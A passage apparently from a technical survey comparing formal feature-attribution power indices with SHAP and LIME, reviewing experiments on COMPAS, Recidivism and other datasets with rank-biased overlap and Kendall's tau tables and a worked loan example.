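Every index except SHAP meets the experiment's standard. Banzhaf does so by only a thousandth and responsibility only by a tie, while Holler–Packel gives the sensitive feature twice the score of any other. The tie arises because the shortest set contains both features. The ties in the real experiment probably have the same cause, since the two rules would agree about half the time by chance.

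SHAP fails here because only one random record in 1,024 has all ten fields right. If SHAP averaged only over realistic records, the sensitive feature would get the whole score of 0.5 and the harmless one would get zero. So the experiment shows the danger of averaging over made-up records, not of averaging in general.

Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel ranked race or gender first equally often in all four attacks and differed only in the lower places. Under the attack on SHAP, Deegan–Packel ranked the first invented feature second in 55.2% of COMPAS cases, and Holler–Packel did so in 47.0%. A difference in this direction would be expected if the invented features belong to short sets, because Deegan–Packel gives short sets more weight. Biradar and colleagues leave an empirical comparison of their indices to future work.

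### How similar are the rankings?

Huang and colleagues came closer to such a comparison when they tested their AxFi scores, which credit features for ruling out adversarial examples. They compared the Shapley and Banzhaf versions with each other, with the Deegan–Packel index and with SHAP. They left out Holler–Packel, and they didn't compute Shapley–Shubik or Banzhaf on the sufficiency game.

They measured agreement by *rank-biased overlap*, which compares the top of two rankings at several depths. If $A_d$ is the share of features that the two top-$d$ lists have in common, then with their settings the overlap is

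$$\sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{A_d}{2^d}.$$

First place therefore counts for half, and identical rankings score 31/32, or 0.97. Swapping only the top two features lowers the overlap to 0.47. In the loan game, if we list ties alphabetically, Shapley–Shubik ranks the conditions A, B, C, D, E and Deegan–Packel ranks them A, C, D, E, B. Their overlap is 0.79, although B falls from second place to last.

These are the average overlaps for the classifiers in the experiment, using absolute values of SHAP.

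| Model | Dataset | AxFi: Shapley and Banzhaf | AxFi (Shapley) and Deegan–Packel | AxFi (Shapley) and SHAP | Deegan–Packel and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Adult | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Single tree | COMPAS | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Single tree | Recidivism | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Boosted trees | Diabetes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Boosted trees | Vehicle | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
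| Boosted trees | Wine | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Logistic regression | Openstack | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | Qt | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

On the Recidivism data, the overlap between the Shapley and Banzhaf versions was never below 0.92, so they agreed on the first and second feature in every tested case. This agreement follows partly from their formulas. The factors $1/|Y|$ and $1/2^{|Y|-1}$ that they apply to a minimal changing set $Y$ are equal for sets of one or two features and close for sets of three, at 1/3 and 1/4. For a set of ten, they are 1/10 and 1/512. Larger sets may explain the exception on the Vehicle data, where the overlap fell to 0.09 in at least one case.

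We therefore can't infer from the close agreement how Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf compare on the sufficiency game of a tree ensemble. No experiment is needed for the two logistic regressions, because their games are weighted votes, in which the two indices always rank the features in the same order.

The choice of game made much more difference. Since the Shapley version of AxFi is a weighted Deegan–Packel index on minimal changing sets, comparing it with the ordinary Deegan–Packel index mostly shows the effect of using the other list. On Wine, the overlap never exceeded 0.28, so the two scores never agreed on the top feature. Ties may have contributed, because rank-biased overlap needs a strict order, so the software has to break them somehow.

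On Openstack and Qt, where the models predict whether a change to a program will introduce a bug, the agreement with SHAP is so low that it could be chance. Two random rankings of 13 features, the number in Openstack, have an average overlap of 0.14. The disagreement may come from features with a wide range, such as the number of lines changed. SHAP compares a feature's value with the average, so this feature gets a score near zero when a change has a typical number of lines. The same feature can have the largest weight in the sufficiency game because a guarantee has to cover the most extreme number of lines.

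Huang and colleagues also show a single Recidivism case with 15 features. The Banzhaf version of AxFi, Deegan–Packel and SHAP all have the same top four features, though not in the same order: age, prison violations, earlier convictions, and whether the crime was against property. A reader would probably call this good agreement, yet the overlap between two rankings could be as low as 0.17 if one had the top four in the reverse order of the other. Low averages in the table can therefore hide agreement about which features matter.

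Among the lower-ranked features, SHAP gives almost no credit to months served, marital status and whether the crime was against a person, while Deegan–Packel and AxFi give them clearly more. Deegan–Packel ranks months served above marital status, and AxFi does the reverse. Huang and colleagues regard the near-zero SHAP scores as a danger in high-stakes uses, but this assumes that users need to know what part each feature plays in guaranteeing the decision.

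### Formal feature attribution as the yardstick

Yu and colleagues built that assumption into their measurement. They trained boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets and computed exact formal feature attribution, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain each feature. They then took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and measured how far they were from the exact attributions.

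| Comparison with formal feature attribution, averages by dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Error (sum of the differences over all features) | 1.39 to 5.13 | 1.40 to 4.76 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.36 to 0.22 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.39 to 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.67 |

*Kendall's tau* is the share of pairs of features that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The SHAP and LIME rankings were therefore nearly unrelated to those from formal feature attribution on many of these datasets. The same was true for logistic regression on Openstack and Qt, where tau ranged from −0.13 to 0.05.

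SHAP did better on small images. In images of 100 pixels, its tau was 0.48 for a model that distinguishes a handwritten 1 from a 3, and 0.47 for one that distinguishes a 1 from a 7. LIME's tau was negative for both. Yu and colleagues also tested their own method of stopping the search early. After ten seconds, the method's tau was 0.49 and 0.52, hardly better than SHAP, which took less than a second. After 20 minutes, it reached 0.80 and 0.89.

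The full list could not be computed for images of 784 pixels, so the reference was the result of the same search after two hours. This gives the shorter runs an advantage, because the longer run also finds the sets they find. Early stopping is meant to estimate formal feature attribution, so it has to be judged against it in some way, as Yu and colleagues do in their second paper. SHAP, however, is not meant to estimate formal feature attribution.

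In the loan game, the attribution for the applicant who meets all five conditions is 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for each of the others. We can treat these numbers as the true values and compare each of the other scores with them after dividing it by its largest value.

| Score | Error | Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 1.27 | 0.14 |
| Banzhaf | 1.24 | 0.14 |
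| Deegan–Packel | 0.33 | 1 |

Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf are calculated exactly here, from the same sufficiency game that formal feature attribution uses. Their errors are still slightly larger than SHAP's, and their tau is the same, because they rank B second instead of last, not because of a miscalculation. A tau of 0.14 is well within the range that Yu and colleagues found for SHAP, so we can't tell from their results how much of the disagreement comes from averaging and how much from the choice of index.

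Yu and colleagues write that LIME and SHAP often fail to grasp the "real" feature attribution. Their conclusion is more careful and recommends fast approximations only "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure of feature attribution". The experiments give no reason to agree, because they use formal feature attribution (FFA) as the reference, and any score matches itself perfectly. If Shapley–Shubik were the reference in the loan game, FFA would have the tau of 0.14.

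### Looking for an independent answer

Relevance is a more neutral test, because all four power indices give zero to irrelevant features and only to those. Yu and colleagues' criticism that SHAP and LIME give credit to irrelevant features therefore doesn't depend on formal feature attribution in particular, though it still depends on the sufficiency game. Relevance also can't help anyone choose among the four indices.

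In one COMPAS case, formal feature attribution gives the highest score to the column that records whether a defendant is Asian, although the defendant is African American and has a 0 in that column. LIME also scores that column highest, but SHAP gives it very little weight. The guarantee behind the formal attribution has to cover records marked as both Asian and African American, which probably never occur in the data. Which score is wrong therefore also depends on whether such records matter.

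A model with a planted bias avoids some of this, because its designer knows which rule it applies to which records. From that we can tell which feature should come first in a simple case, but not whether race should get 51% of the credit or 67%, or how to order features that work together.

Rankings can also be tested by fixing features from the highest score down and counting how many it takes to guarantee the decision. In the loan game, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf need two, A and B, while Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel need three. But this test isn't neutral either, because it favors rankings that put short sufficient sets first. In Létoffé and colleagues' example against the responsibility index, that index needs only features 1 and 8, while the four power indices need three features. The responsibility index therefore does better on this test with the ranking they objected to, which puts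 feature 2 below features 1 and 8.

None of these experiments runs all four indices on the same cases, tests a language model, or checks whether the scores help people understand or respond to a decision. Naudot and colleagues wrote in 2026 that choosing a power index for a given explanation task is still understudied.

The missing comparison of the four indices would take fairly little computation for models whose minimal sufficient sets a program can list in full. We can compute Deegan–Packel and Holler–Packel directly from the list. We can estimate Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf without further solver queries by drawing random orders or sets of features and checking whether they contain a set on the list.
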